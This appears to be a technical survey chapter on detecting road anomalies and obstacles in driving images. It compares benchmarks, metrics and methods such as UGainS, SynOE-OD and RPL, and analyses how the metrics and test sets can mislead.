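The *OoDIS* benchmark also uses AP, but counts objects instead of pixels. Each predicted object has a confidence score and counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a true object reaches a cut-off. AP50 uses a cut-off of 50%, while AP averages the results for ten cut-offs from 50% to 95%. Suppose a crate is 30 pixels wide and high, and the predicted box is the right size but lies 5 pixels too far right and 5 too low. The boxes share 625 pixels and together cover 1,175, so the IoU is 53% and the prediction counts as correct only at the 50% cut-off. If the same crate is farther away and only 6 pixels wide and high, an error of one pixel in each direction gives the same IoU.

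A detector can have a high pixel AP, the metric used in earlier sections, and still miss most of the obstacles. *UGainS* (Nekrasov, Hermans and colleagues, 2023) calculates both pixel AP and object-based AP for a hypothetical detector that finds only the 25 largest of the 188 objects in the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set. Its pixel AP is 69.03, but its object-based AP is 13.82.

UGainS separates anomalies with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines the object at a given point in an image. It thresholds an RbA score map and selects 50 flagged pixels by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds the pixel farthest from those already chosen. SAM produces a mask for each point, and the object's confidence is the mean RbA score inside the mask. Because several points often fall on one object, UGainS then removes duplicate masks. Without this step, object AP on the Fishyscapes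 validation set was 6.12 instead of 29.75.

Nekrasov and colleagues also gave SAM one point at the centre of every true object. AP still reached only 49.94, so inaccurate masks or confidence scores remain a problem even when SAM is given every object's location. Replacing SAM's own confidence with the RbA score lowered AP to 36.18, because RbA gives some real anomalies low scores. In normal use, the sampled points missed 28% of the objects, so UGainS had no direct prompt for them. Increasing the number of points to 300 lowered AP to 24.44 as false masks increased.

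The next table shows average results for masks and boxes on *OoDIS*. UGainS and Mask2Anomaly train on COCO objects as outliers, but U3HS, which groups uncertain pixels by learned features, does not.

| Method | Mask AP | Mask AP50 | Box AP | Box AP50 | Predictions per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | 25.19 | 42.81 | 11.14 | 16.75 | 12.4 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 13.73 | 24.30 | 1.24 | 2.23 | 9.7 |
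| U3HS | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 3.8 |

Box scores are lower partly because a few stray pixels can stretch a bounding box while barely changing the overlap of the masks. UGainS is much better than Mask2Anomaly on objects smaller than 1,000 pixels, with a mask AP of 8.50 compared with 1.32, but Mask2Anomaly leads by 32.19 to 17.41 on objects larger than 10,000 pixels. UGainS predicts 12.4 objects per image, while the test sets contain about 2.2 on average. Many of these predictions have low scores because Nekrasov and colleagues deliberately used low confidence thresholds.

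### SynOE-OD: adding a class to an object detector

An ordinary object detector proposes boxes and assigns each one a known class. During training, it treats anything unlabeled as background, so it may produce no box for a mattress. A segmentation network at least gives the mattress's pixels a score. Sadia Ilyas and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*. Their method, SynOE-OD, paints anomalies into street images and trains the detector to find them as one additional class. UNCOVER had earlier added such a class, using objects from COCO and another image collection.

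SynOE-OD trains on images from NuImages, a street dataset, with seven known classes. ChatGPT supplied the list of 90 unusual objects, including sofas, tyres, crocodiles and penguins. Stable Diffusion paints them over known objects or onto free road, using a crop that includes the surroundings. Crop centres are at least 512 pixels apart so that the new objects do not overlap.

Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector that finds objects named in a text prompt, then checks each painted region:

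1. If it finds the requested object, its box replaces the original one. A penguin painted over a car may fill only part of the car's box.
2. If a known object was replaced, Grounding DINO receives both names, such as "penguin" and "car". If it answers "car", Stable Diffusion has drawn another car, and SynOE-OD restores the original image and label.
3. If it finds nothing, SynOE-OD discards the box.

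Grounding DINO searches only a crop because it often missed the painted object in the full image. The third check can still cause errors when Grounding DINO fails to recognise a strange object. The object then stays in the image without a label, and the detector learns to treat it as background.

The final NuImages training set has 10,702 images with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 painted anomalies. Ilyas and colleagues used it to fine-tune two versions of the DINO-DETR detector and one of Grounding DINO. For the *OoDIS* results below, which are box AP in percent, they added 2,975 Cityscapes images with painted anomalies to the training set.

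| Detector | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | 8.1 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| Grounding DINO, prompts only | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| SynOE-OD, DINO-DETR with ResNet-50 | 48.8 | 26.9 | 35.3 |
| SynOE-OD, DINO-DETR with Swin-L | 57.6 | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| SynOE-OD, Grounding DINO with Swin-T | 55.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

The best results, 57.6, 29.4 and 39.2, come from two different detectors. SynOE-OD scores far higher than UGainS, but so does Grounding DINO with text prompts and no training on painted anomalies. Much of the gap on RoadObstacle therefore comes from using a strong object detector. Fine-tuning improves Grounding DINO by about 7 points on both RoadObstacle and RoadAnomaly and by 16.5 on Fishyscapes, though some of this improvement may come from training on street images in general.

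The DINO-DETR results are clearer evidence that the painted anomalies help. Trained on the original NuImages images with ResNet-50, the detector had an AP of 12.0 on RoadObstacle and 2.4 on RoadAnomaly when any predicted box counted as an anomaly. Training on the painted images raised these to 48.7 and 26.0. Both versions started from COCO weights, so the detector had already learned to draw boxes around sheep, dogs and other objects outside the street classes.

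### Misses and false alarms per obstacle

AP doesn't show how often a car would miss an obstacle or react to a false one. Ilyas and colleagues also report counts for the ResNet-50 version trained only on NuImages. The last two columns show the errors divided by the number of real objects.

| Test set | Real objects | Found | Missed | False detections | Misses per object | False alarms per object |
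|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 474 | 83 | 471 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 419 | 312 | 1,222 | 0.43 | 1.67 |
| Lost and Found | 1,928 | 1,245 | 683 | 2,565 | 0.35 | 1.33 |

On RoadObstacle, the detector misses about one obstacle in seven, and half of its detections are false (about 1.1 false detections per image). On RoadAnomaly, it misses more than two in five, and three quarters of its detections are false (about 12 per image). Part of the difference is due to the labels, which ignore everything outside the drivable area in RoadObstacle but cover almost the whole scene in RoadAnomaly.

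These numbers also depend on the confidence cut-off, which Ilyas and colleagues do not state for the counts. With a higher cut-off, the detector would make fewer false detections but miss more objects. Recall alone can be misleading. For example, the same detector trained without painted anomalies found 445 objects on RoadAnomaly, 26 more than SynOE-OD, but made 6,772 false detections.

RoadAnomaly is harder partly because its web photographs have unfamiliar viewpoints and some show dense groups of animals, while the training images contain at most three anomalies each. Small objects are especially difficult. The Grounding DINO version has an AP of 7.4 on small objects in RoadAnomaly and 64.2 on large ones. On RoadObstacle, where small objects usually stand alone on the road, it reaches 46.1 on small objects and 87.0 on large ones.

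### Label quality, amount and content

Box accuracy mattered more than any other property of the painted anomalies that Ilyas and colleagues tested. When they trained on the original boxes instead of those corrected by Grounding DINO, AP fell from 46.9 to 1.3 on RoadObstacle and from 29.3 to 1.9 on Lost and Found. A detector trained on loose boxes may still find the obstacle, but if it predicts a box twice as wide and high as the object, the IoU is 25% and the detection counts as false.

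Missing labels also make detectors worse. Ilyas and colleagues removed the labels of 2,741 painted anomalies but left the objects in the images. On RoadAnomaly, AP fell from 26.0 to 20.0 for DINO-DETR with ResNet-50 and from 29.3 to 20.1 for Grounding DINO. Restoring the cars that Stable Diffusion had redrawn improved detection of known objects instead, raising AP for cars from 51.0 to 54.7.

Once the training set contains some anomalies, their number matters much less. The next table shows how AP changed when Ilyas and colleagues kept only some of the painted images and replaced the rest with the original street scenes.

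| AP measured on | None kept | 25% kept | 50% kept | 70% kept | All kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 12.0 | 46.4 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 48.7 |
| RoadAnomaly | 2.4 | 26.1 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 26.0 |
| Lost and Found | 5.2 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 32.2 |
| Known classes | 40.4 | 40.0 | 39.9 | 39.2 | 38.7 |

Training on a quarter of the painted images provides most of the benefit and lowers the score on known classes by only 0.4 points, compared with 1.7 points when all of them are used. The loss is greatest for rare classes whose objects Stable Diffusion painted over, such as bicycles and trailers. In a separate comparison, scores fell by less than a point for pedestrians and buses, which it never replaced.

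To test the effect of content, Ilyas and colleagues removed the 20 object types that also appear in the test sets. AP for DINO-DETR with ResNet-50 fell by 1.5 points on RoadObstacle and Lost and Found and by 0.2 on RoadAnomaly. When they removed 20 other types as a control, AP fell by no more than 0.5. With Grounding DINO, AP on Lost and Found was slightly lower after the control removal (25.1) than after removing the test objects (25.6). Matching the test objects therefore seems to matter little, as Tian and colleagues also found when they pasted objects from only a few COCO classes. But these detectors had seen many kinds of object in earlier training, so the experiment doesn't show how they handle entirely new objects.

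The length of training affected results more than the choice of objects. With ResNet-50, AP on Lost and Found fell from 36.1 after one pass through the training data to 27.5 after four, averaged over three runs. In one of these runs, AP on known classes rose from 34.4 to 41.4. A developer who stops training when known-class performance peaks would get a worse anomaly detector, and would need to test it on real anomalies to notice.

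## What the road-anomaly benchmarks measure

Researchers test most road-anomaly detectors on four image datasets: Lost and Found, Fishyscapes, Road Anomaly and SegmentMeIfYouCan. The datasets differ in how the objects got into the images, which pixels count towards the score and how rare the anomalous pixels are, so the same average precision (AP) can be a good result on one and a poor result on another.

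### Lost and Found and Fishyscapes

In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) recorded 112 stereo video sequences from a car approaching objects on the road, such as a tyre, a toy car and a length of timber. In every tenth frame, they outlined the obstacles precisely and the free road roughly, and left the rest of the scene unlabelled.

Their paper gives 2,104 labelled frames, 1,036 for training and 1,068 for testing, but the released dataset is larger. The TensorFlow software library's catalogue also gives a total of 2,104, but lists 1,036 training and 1,203 test images. Detector papers use 1,203 too, so this is the better number for the test set.

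The number of object types also varies between papers. Pinggera and colleagues count 37, with 28 in the training part and nine that appear only in the test part. The test part contains 35 of them, at five locations. Chan and colleagues give 13 scenes and nine kinds of anomaly for the test images, but 13 is the number of locations in the whole dataset and nine matches the number of objects missing from the training part, so both figures probably describe something other than the full test part. A detector trained on Cityscapes has not been trained on the Lost and Found images, so most of the 35 types are new to it.

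Lost and Found labels children and bicycles as obstacles, although Cityscapes has classes for both. Chan and colleagues removed the images that contain them, along with some invalid labels. The resulting version, LostAndFound-NoKnown, has 1,043 test images with 1,709 labelled regions.

Blum and colleagues also removed children and bicycles when they built Fishyscapes Lost and Found from the same recordings. They labeled buildings, trees and the rest of the scene, so false alarms in those areas count. They published 100 images for validation and withheld the labels of 275 test images from other locations. Chan and colleagues list 373 validation images in one table, but the correct number is 100, as their text says. The figure of 373 is close to the 375 images in both parts combined.

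For Fishyscapes Static, Blum and colleagues pasted objects from 12 classes of the Pascal VOC photo collection into Cityscapes validation images. Size and position are random, though cows and dogs appear more often in the lower half and birds in the upper half. Some images have artificial fog, which stops a program from finding the object by comparing the image with the Cityscapes original. The set has 30 public and 1,000 hidden images. A third part, Fishyscapes Web, uses objects from recent internet images, and the organisers planned to replace it every three months to expose detectors that had overfitted to the fixed sets.

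*Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that all the original photographs used to build Fishyscapes were taken in daytime and clear weather. A good Fishyscapes score is therefore no evidence that a detector works at night.

### Road Anomaly and *SegmentMeIfYouCan*

Road Anomaly, from *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, consists of 60 web photographs of animals and other unusual objects on or near roads. Its labels are public. Chan and colleagues turned it into RoadAnomaly21, the anomaly track of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, by removing poor images, correcting labels and adding 68 photographs. The new set has 100 images, so about 32 of the original 60 must remain. Results on the two sets are therefore not independent, and although RoadAnomaly21's test labels are withheld, earlier labels for about a third of its images are public.

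RoadAnomaly21 contains 26 types of anomaly, and every image shows a different scene. Chan and colleagues give 262 labelled regions in most places but 259 in an analysis of object size. The correct count is 262, because it reproduces the published F1 for entropy maximisation. At a cut-off of 0.5, this method missed 115 regions and produced 421 false ones, which gives the published F1 of 294/830 = 35.4% with 262 regions but 35.0% with 259.

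For RoadObstacle21, the obstacle track, researchers placed stuffed toys, sleighs, tree stumps and other objects on roads in Switzerland and Germany. The 327 test images, 105 of them from *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, show 31 types of object on several road surfaces, including gravel and wet asphalt. Another 85 images show night scenes and extreme weather, but Chan and colleagues left these out of their main results.

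| Test set | Origin of the objects | Images with public labels | Images with hidden labels | Scored area | Anomalous share of scored pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | Placed on the road | 1,043 | None | Road | 0.78% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Placed on the road | 100 | 275 | Whole scene | 0.28% (public part) |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted | 30 | 1,000 | Whole scene | 2.4% |
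| Road Anomaly | Web photographs | 60 | None | Whole scene | – |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Web photographs | 10 | 100 | Whole scene | 14.4% |
| RoadObstacle21 | Placed on the road | 30 | 327 | Road | 0.31% |

The last column gives the share of scored pixels that are obstacles, which is also the AP that random scores would get. Papers usually quote a smaller share because they include ignored pixels in the total. Chan and colleagues state that obstacles cover 0.12% of all pixels in RoadObstacle21 and drivable road about 39%. Obstacles therefore make up 0.12/39.2 = 0.31% of the scored pixels. In Lost and Found, obstacles also cover 0.12% of all pixels, but free road covers only 15.3%, so the share is 0.78%.

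### Ignored regions and hidden labels

All the benchmarks exclude some pixels, labelled void, from scoring. RoadObstacle21 and Lost and Found exclude everything outside the road, so false detections there don't lower a detector's score. RoadAnomaly21 scores most of the scene but excludes ambiguous regions and things of little interest, such as street lights, mountains and water. Fishyscapes Static excludes the void regions of Cityscapes because they may contain unfamiliar objects.

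The same images can also be scored in more than one way. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* evaluated Fishyscapes Lost and Found only on the drivable area. Although the Fishyscapes organisers calculated those scores, they aren't directly comparable with results for the whole scene.

Developers enter Fishyscapes by submitting a program, which the organisers run on the test images. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* publishes its test images, and developers submit their predictions. This is easier for participants but lets them look at the scenes while they design a detector. The hidden part of Fishyscapes Lost and Found is not entirely secret either, because its images come from a public dataset that already includes obstacle outlines.

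The default *SegmentMeIfYouCan* processing also discards predicted regions smaller than 500 pixels on the anomaly track and 50 on the obstacle track. Chan and colleagues say that they based these limits on the smallest labelled objects, but the smallest have only 122 and 18 pixels. On the anomaly track, any remaining region can overlap an isolated 122-pixel object by at most 122/500 = 0.24. The lowest cut-off for component F1 is 0.25, so the default evaluation counts that object as missed however well the detector marks it.

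Participants may replace this processing with their own, but without the filter, entropy maximisation produced 758 false regions on RoadObstacle21 instead of 158 at a cut-off of 0.5, and its mean F1 fell from 54.2 to 30.3.

### Why a low false positive rate can mislead

Suppose a test set has 2,000,000 scored pixels, of which 0.12%, or 2,400, are anomalous, and a detector has an FPR95 of 0.81%, as PEBAL does on Lost and Found. At the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, the detector flags 2,280 anomalous pixels and about 16,200 of the 1,997,600 normal ones. About 12% of the flagged pixels are therefore anomalous.

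More generally, if $\pi$ is the anomalous share of the scored pixels, the precision at this threshold is

$$\frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR95}}$$

For half of the flagged pixels to be anomalous in the example, FPR95 would have to fall to 0.11%.

PEBAL's precision is higher on the real Lost and Found images than in the example because obstacles there make up 0.78% of the scored pixels. With that share, an FPR95 of 0.81% gives a precision of about 48%. On RoadAnomaly21, entropy maximisation has an FPR95 of 15.0%, more than 18 times as high, but its precision is 52% because anomalies make up a much larger share of the pixels in that set.

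Precision would be much lower in real driving, because most frames from a car contain no anomaly, while every image in RoadAnomaly21 and Fishyscapes Lost and Found contains at least one. If only one frame in 100 contained an obstacle in the example, precision would drop from 12% to 0.14%. The false-positive pixels may form only a few regions, so pixel precision doesn't translate directly into the number of times a car would brake.

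### Different metrics, different winners

In the results that Chan and colleagues report for LostAndFound-NoKnown, the three best methods by AP come out in a different order under each metric:

| Method | AP | FPR95 | Mean component F1 | Missed regions | False regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing the road | 83.0 | 35.7 | 56.9 | 749 | 646 |
| SynBoost | 81.8 | 4.6 | 53.0 | 930 | 230 |
| Entropy maximisation | 77.9 | 9.7 | 55.0 | 781 | 598 |

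The last two columns give the errors at a cut-off of 0.5. Lis and colleagues later reported lower F1 scores for the same methods, but the methods ranked in the same order.

The erasing method has the highest AP and by far the worst FPR95. This is possible because the hardest 5% of anomalous pixels can change AP by at most 5 points, while FPR95 depends on the score threshold that separates those pixels from the other 95%. If a detector gives a few obstacles the same score as the road, its FPR95 becomes very high even when it finds everything else.

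Methods with similar component F1 scores can make different kinds of errors. At a cut-off of 0.5, all three methods have an F1 between 57 and 58, but SynBoost produces about a third as many false regions as the erasing method and misses 181 more obstacles. A developer who worries most about collisions would prefer the erasing method, and one who worries about needless braking would prefer SynBoost. A different threshold would change the balance between false regions and missed obstacles.

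The reversal can be even larger with older methods. On the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, the untrained Mahalanobis distance has a lower AP than SynBoost (32.9 against 64.9) but a better FPR95 (8.7 against 30.9). Among newer detectors, Mask2Anomaly has a higher AP than PEBAL (86.59 against 78.29) but a worse FPR95 (5.75 against 0.81), according to *Anomaly Detection On Lost And Found*, HyperAI's list of published results.

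### Scores from 2021 to 2026

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* lets participants use any network and any training data, though its results mark which methods need outliers. A higher score may therefore come from a better backbone or more varied street images. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, for example, Papers With Code 2's *Anomaly Detection on Fishyscapes L&F* lists an AP of 69.43 for a detector that also trained on normal images from Vistas and WildDash. The leading entry, cDNP, has an AP of 69.8 with outlier exposure and 62.2 without it.

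The table below follows the two *SegmentMeIfYouCan* tracks, using published papers. A dash marks an entry without a confirmed value.

| Year | Detector | Outliers in training | Backbone | Images | AP, anomaly track | AP, obstacle track | F1, obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Softmax confidence | None | WideResNet38 | Test | 28.0 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| 2021 | SynBoost | Cityscapes void regions | WideResNet38 | Test | 56.4 | 70.3 | 40.4 |
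| 2021 | Entropy maximisation | COCO photographs | WideResNet38 | Test | 85.5 | 85.1 | 54.2 |
| 2022 | DenseHybrid | Pasted objects | DenseNet | Test | 78.0 | 87.1 | 50.7 |
| 2022 | RPL | Pasted objects and COCO photographs | WideResNet38 | Validation | 88.55 | 96.91 | – |
| 2022 | RbA | Pasted objects | Swin-B | Test | – | – | 60.9 |
| 2023 | Mask2Anomaly | Pasted objects | ResNet-50 | Test | 88.7 | – | 69.8 |
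| 2026 | VL-Anomaly | – | Same as Mask2Anomaly | Probably test | About 95 | – | 70.1 |
| 2026 | Query-guided polygons with CLIP | None | – | Unconfirmed | 92.83 | – | – |

VL-Anomaly comes from *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), which reports a gain of 6.4 points of AP over Mask2Anomaly on the anomaly track. The table's value of about 95 is this gain added to Mask2Anomaly's 88.7. The method in the last row needs no retraining and comes from *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*. Its AP of 92.83 would put it ahead of Mask2Anomaly if measured on the hidden test images, but would be less remarkable if measured on the ten public images, since Mask2Anomaly has scored 93.0 on the track without pasted objects, probably on those images.

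Outlier training produced the largest improvement, in the first year. Softmax confidence and entropy maximisation use the same type of network, so most of the rise in AP from 28.0 to 85.5 on the anomaly track comes from training on COCO photographs. AP on this track then rose by only about 10 points in five years, even though researchers introduced mask-based networks and models trained on text.

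Component F1 on the obstacle track took longer to improve. It rose from 54.2 in 2021 to 67.1 in 2022, when Lis and colleagues matched pasted objects to the perspective of the road, and to 69.8 in 2023. VL-Anomaly reached 70.1 in 2026, only 0.3 points higher.

Some early component scores don't belong in such a table because the metric changed. The April 2021 preprint of *SegmentMeIfYouCan* used the adjusted overlap to decide whether a predicted region was false. The later version uses the share of the region that is anomalous, so a region covering only part of an obstacle is less likely to count as false.

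### Choosing a checkpoint on the public images

The public labels are meant for checking and tuning. Blum and colleagues allow developers to tune settings on their validation images but not to train on them. Chan and colleagues advise against even fine-tuning on theirs, because the images show too few road surfaces and types of obstacle. The anomaly track has ten public images with 16 labelled regions, and the obstacle track has 30 images with 45 regions.

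Many papers nevertheless report their main results on public images, and some use those same images to choose which checkpoint to keep. Choosing a checkpoint this way makes the reported score too high. Suppose AP varies randomly between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 3 points, similar to the spread between PEBAL's random seeds in the test of object variety. The best of 20 independent checkpoints would then score about 5.6 points above the average, even if all 20 were equally good on new images. The effect is smaller in practice because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other.

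PEBAL's AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found was almost 15 points lower on the hidden test than on the validation images that Tian and colleagues used to select the checkpoint. SynBoost's AP fell even further, from 64.9 to 43.2, so part of the gap probably comes from harder test scenes. A hidden-test score avoids the bias from checkpoint selection if developers submit only once or twice, but not if they submit many versions and publish the best. On public data, developers could avoid the bias by fixing the length of training in advance, or by selecting the checkpoint on one dataset and reporting the score on another.

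### Saturation on the obstacle images

Pixel scores on the public obstacle images can't rise much further. RbA already has an AP of about 98 in the comparisons by de Jorge and colleagues and in *ClimaOoD*, which probably used the 30 public images. The set has 45 objects, so the outline of a single large one could account for a half-point difference. Fishyscapes Static has a similar problem. On the 30 public images from that benchmark, VL-Anomaly's AUROC is 98.7, only 0.4 points above Mask2Anomaly's.

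The task is far from solved. In 2021, entropy maximisation had an AP of 85.1 and an FPR95 of 0.8 on the hidden obstacle images, but at a cut-off of 0.5 it missed 177 of the 388 obstacles and produced 158 false regions. Even at an F1 of 70, about the best value in the table, a detector with equal numbers of misses and false regions misses three obstacles in ten. Misses include obstacles that a detector marks too loosely or only in part.

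The 2025 survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* still compares methods on the obstacle track and LostAndFound-NoKnown. *SAFe*, published in September 2026, uses both *SegmentMeIfYouCan* tracks, along with the separate object labels of *OoDIS* and a larger dataset called ISSU. On ISSU, it also reports TPR5, the share of anomalous pixels that a detector catches while wrongly flagging 5% of the normal ones. A few very hard pixels don't ruin this score, but a detector can score well despite many false alarms. If 0.12% of the pixels were anomalous, even a detector with a perfect TPR5 would have a precision of only 2.3%.

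## How these detectors fail, and tests that show it

A benchmark score does not show why a detector fails. A missed crate and a false alarm on wet asphalt need different fixes, and a detector can also score well for a bad reason, such as reacting to traces of image editing. Tests that change one thing at a time can distinguish these cases.

### Traces of insertion

Detectors do much better on the pasted objects in Fishyscapes Static than on the real objects in Fishyscapes Lost and Found. The table shows results on the hidden test images, as listed in the comparisons by Tian et al. and Xia et al.

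| Detector | Outliers in training | AP, pasted | AP, real | FPR95, pasted | FPR95, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | None | 12.88 | 1.77 | 39.83 | 44.85 |
| Entropy maximisation | Whole COCO photographs | 86.55 | 29.96 | 8.55 | 35.14 |
| Outlier head | Pasted ImageNet content | 96.76 | 31.31 | 0.29 | 19.02 |
| PEBAL | Pasted COCO objects | 92.38 | 44.17 | 1.73 | 7.58 |
| RPL | Pasted COCO objects and photographs | 95.96 | 55.39 | 0.52 | 2.27 |

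The outlier head is the separate output in the design by Bevandić and colleagues. The AP of 84.02 on pasted objects quoted earlier for this design is probably from another version of it.

One explanation is that training on composites teaches a network to recognise signs of pasting. *DeePaste* (2021), a paper on synthetic training images in general, argues that artefacts at the border of a pasted object strongly affect how a trained system handles real images. But the two test sets differ in other ways. Blum and colleagues found a gap even for detectors that had never trained on pasted objects, and attributed it to small objects and unfamiliar scenes. Lost and Found was recorded with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes but shows residential streets, industrial areas and large car parks, while Static uses Cityscapes images as backgrounds. Static's pasted objects may also be easier to detect,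 since the organisers left out any too small to see.

Anomalous pixels are rarer in Lost and Found than in Static, which by itself lowers AP. At the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, the outlier head's precision on Static is about 89%. It would be about 50% if anomalies in Static were as rare as in Lost and Found. Precision on the real Lost and Found images is 1.5%, so rarity explains only part of the gap.

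Entropy maximisation was trained without pasted objects, but its AP is still 57 points lower on real objects than on pasted ones. Learned edges can't explain this gap, which is larger than PEBAL's 48 points and not much smaller than the outlier head's 65. The network may have learned to react to the colours and contrast of photographs from other cameras, which the objects in Static also have.

Blum and colleagues found more direct evidence of sensitivity to editing in Fishyscapes Web, the part that uses new objects from the internet. Between March and June 2019 they changed the colour matching and added motion blur, depth-dependent blur and glow to make the objects fit the scene better. For one of their detectors, which scores pixels by how unusual their features are compared with the training data, AP fell from 78.9 to 41.9 and FPR95 rose from 9.3 to 47.1. The AP of softmax confidence barely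 changed, from 17.7 to 17.8, and that of a network with an extra void class rose from 52.9 to 56.8. The objects also changed between the two editions, but harder objects alone would probably have lowered the other scores as well. The feature-based detector had not trained on pasted objects either, so a detector can be sensitive to editing without such training.

A better test is to paste or paint familiar objects, such as cars and people, into street scenes and compare their scores with those of real cars and people. The software, sizes and positions should be the same as for the unfamiliar objects. If the inserted cars score like real cars, the detector is not simply finding edited pixels. If they score like the inserted unfamiliar objects, it probably is. Size and position must match because a car floating above the road could score high for that reason instead. The test does not suit obstacle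 detectors like that of Lis and colleagues, which should mark a car on the road whether or not it is familiar.

De Jorge and colleagues included such objects in their POC test sets and credited the idea to Fishyscapes, but they did not report a separate score for them. The combined score can hide frequent errors on them. For example, RPL trained with inpainted objects has an FPR95 of 0.4% on their Cityscapes set. If the inserted familiar objects covered 1% of the normal pixels, RPL could wrongly flag 40% of those objects' pixels and still reach this figure.

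Bevandić and colleagues saw a related failure in photographs unlike any street scene. In one, their separate output marked the whole image as foreign, including four people whom the network trained with the uniform target still recognised. They called for test sets with familiar objects in unfamiliar surroundings, which would measure this failure without image editing.

The obvious remedy is to insert objects more realistically. A developer can restyle or inpaint the whole object, or leave a narrow border around it for an inpainting model to fill, as *DeePaste* does. Xia and colleagues combined more realistic composites with a new loss and anomaly score, which raised RPL's AP on the hidden Lost and Found images from 55.39 to 71.42. Its AP on Static barely changed, at 96.51. But on the public images, the new composites account for only about 4 of the 11 points gained, and the score and loss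 account for the rest. A smaller gap between Static and Lost and Found therefore does not prove that insertion traces caused the original gap.

### Unfamiliar streets and weather

Detectors also mistake changes in the street, camera or weather for anomalies. To measure this, a test has to change the conditions but keep the unknown objects the same. The ISSU dataset, from *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar and colleagues, 2025), allows this comparison on Indian roads. It has 3,436 training images without the unknown objects, 980 still test images and 1,138 labelled frames from 103 test videos. Researchers can train one detector on Cityscapes and another on the Indian images, then test both on the same anomalies. They can also use the videos to test the effect of a change of camera.

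An object counts as an anomaly only if it lies within two metres of the road and could damage a vehicle or force it to change course. The table gives results on the still images for four detectors trained on Cityscapes. All four use mask-based networks, and one is a version of PEBAL that the researchers adapted. The last column gives TPR5.

| Detector | Outliers in training | AP | FPR95 | Caught at 5% false positives |
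|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | No | 43.31 | 97.30 | 70.47 |
| RbA | Yes | 56.39 | 80.75 | 78.98 |
| PEBAL | No | 38.80 | 96.62 | 71.09 |
| PEBAL | Yes | 48.32 | 64.88 | 79.66 |
| UNO | Yes | 55.54 | 92.96 | 79.15 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 37.48 | 79.82 | 69.00 |

Outlier training helps RbA and PEBAL on these unfamiliar roads, but training on local streets seems to help more. Among detectors trained on the Indian images, the best AP is 79.2 and the best FPR95 is 3.0, although these may come from different detectors. On the video frames, the best values are only 45.2 and 24.7. The change of camera probably contributes to this drop in performance, and lighting may too, since 24% of the video frames were taken in low light, compared with 13% of the still images.

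Training on Indian streets instead of Cityscapes did not improve UNO's component F1 on the still images (27.7 versus 27.8). The locally trained version covered more of each anomaly, with the average overlap rising from 27.8 to 44.3, but the share of anomalous pixels in its predicted regions fell from 43.3 to 29.1.

Bad weather and darkness also lowered scores on the POC test sets, while generated bad weather in *ClimaOoD* had a smaller effect. Xia and colleagues collected ComsAmy, a benchmark of 468 internet photographs with 48 kinds of anomaly, to test detectors in real weather. Of these photographs, 250 show clear weather and 218 show rain, snow, fog, darkness or sandstorms. The landscapes range from city streets to deserts and polar regions.

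| Detector | AUPRC, clear | AUPRC, adverse | FPR95, clear | FPR95, adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.85 | 19.28 | 68.32 | 83.06 |
| PEBAL | 40.38 | 21.33 | 55.41 | 84.16 |
| RPL | 65.42 | 49.67 | 43.60 | 61.42 |
| RPL with the method of Xia and colleagues | 72.49 | 54.70 | 32.86 | 47.32 |

The detectors performed worst in sandstorms, blizzards and rain, while RPL and Mask2Anomaly performed better at night and in frost and fog. Differences in places and objects may also affect the results. Even in clear weather, RPL's FPR95 of 43.60 is far too high for use in a car.

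Xia and colleagues change both the training images and the anomaly score. Stable Diffusion generates an object from a prompt such as "One dog in the wild", and a second model cuts it out. A third model chooses a position in a Cityscapes image and adjusts the object's size and lighting. The training pool has 25,051 generated objects and 19,449 from COCO.

The new anomaly score adds the softmax entropy $H$ to the free energy $E$:

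$$S = E + H$$

Suppose two pixels have a free energy of −6. The first belongs to an unfamiliar wall, but the network gives "building" most of the probability, so the entropy is only 0.2. The second belongs to a crate, and the network spreads its probability evenly over five classes, so the entropy is 1.6. Free energy can't separate the two pixels, but adding the entropy gives a combined score of −5.8 for the wall and −4.4 for the crate. With 19 classes, entropy cannot exceed 2.94, so adding it cannot correct a large error in the free energy.

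Judging by the stated aim, the training loss is

$$\ell = \begin{cases}-\ln\sigma(E) - H & \text{on pasted pixels}\\ -\ln(1-\sigma(E)) + H & \text{on street pixels}\end{cases}$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. RPL pushes equally hard on every pasted pixel with negative energy. The logarithmic terms here push hardest on pasted pixels that look normal and on street pixels that look anomalous. The published formula also subtracts the entropy on street pixels, which would reward uncertainty about the street and is probably a misprint.

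On the whole of ComsAmy, the new images raised RPL's AUPRC from 59.43 to 63.87, and the new score raised it further to 66.01. The new loss added only 0.11 points there, but almost 6 on Road Anomaly. Training with a quarter of the objects instead of the full pool lowered AUPRC on ComsAmy from 66.12 to 62.32 and raised FPR95 from 38.76 to 48.81. Xia and colleagues do not report repeated runs for this comparison. In PEBAL's experiments on Lost and Found, more objects and classes made little difference, which may mean that object variety matters more on varied roads.

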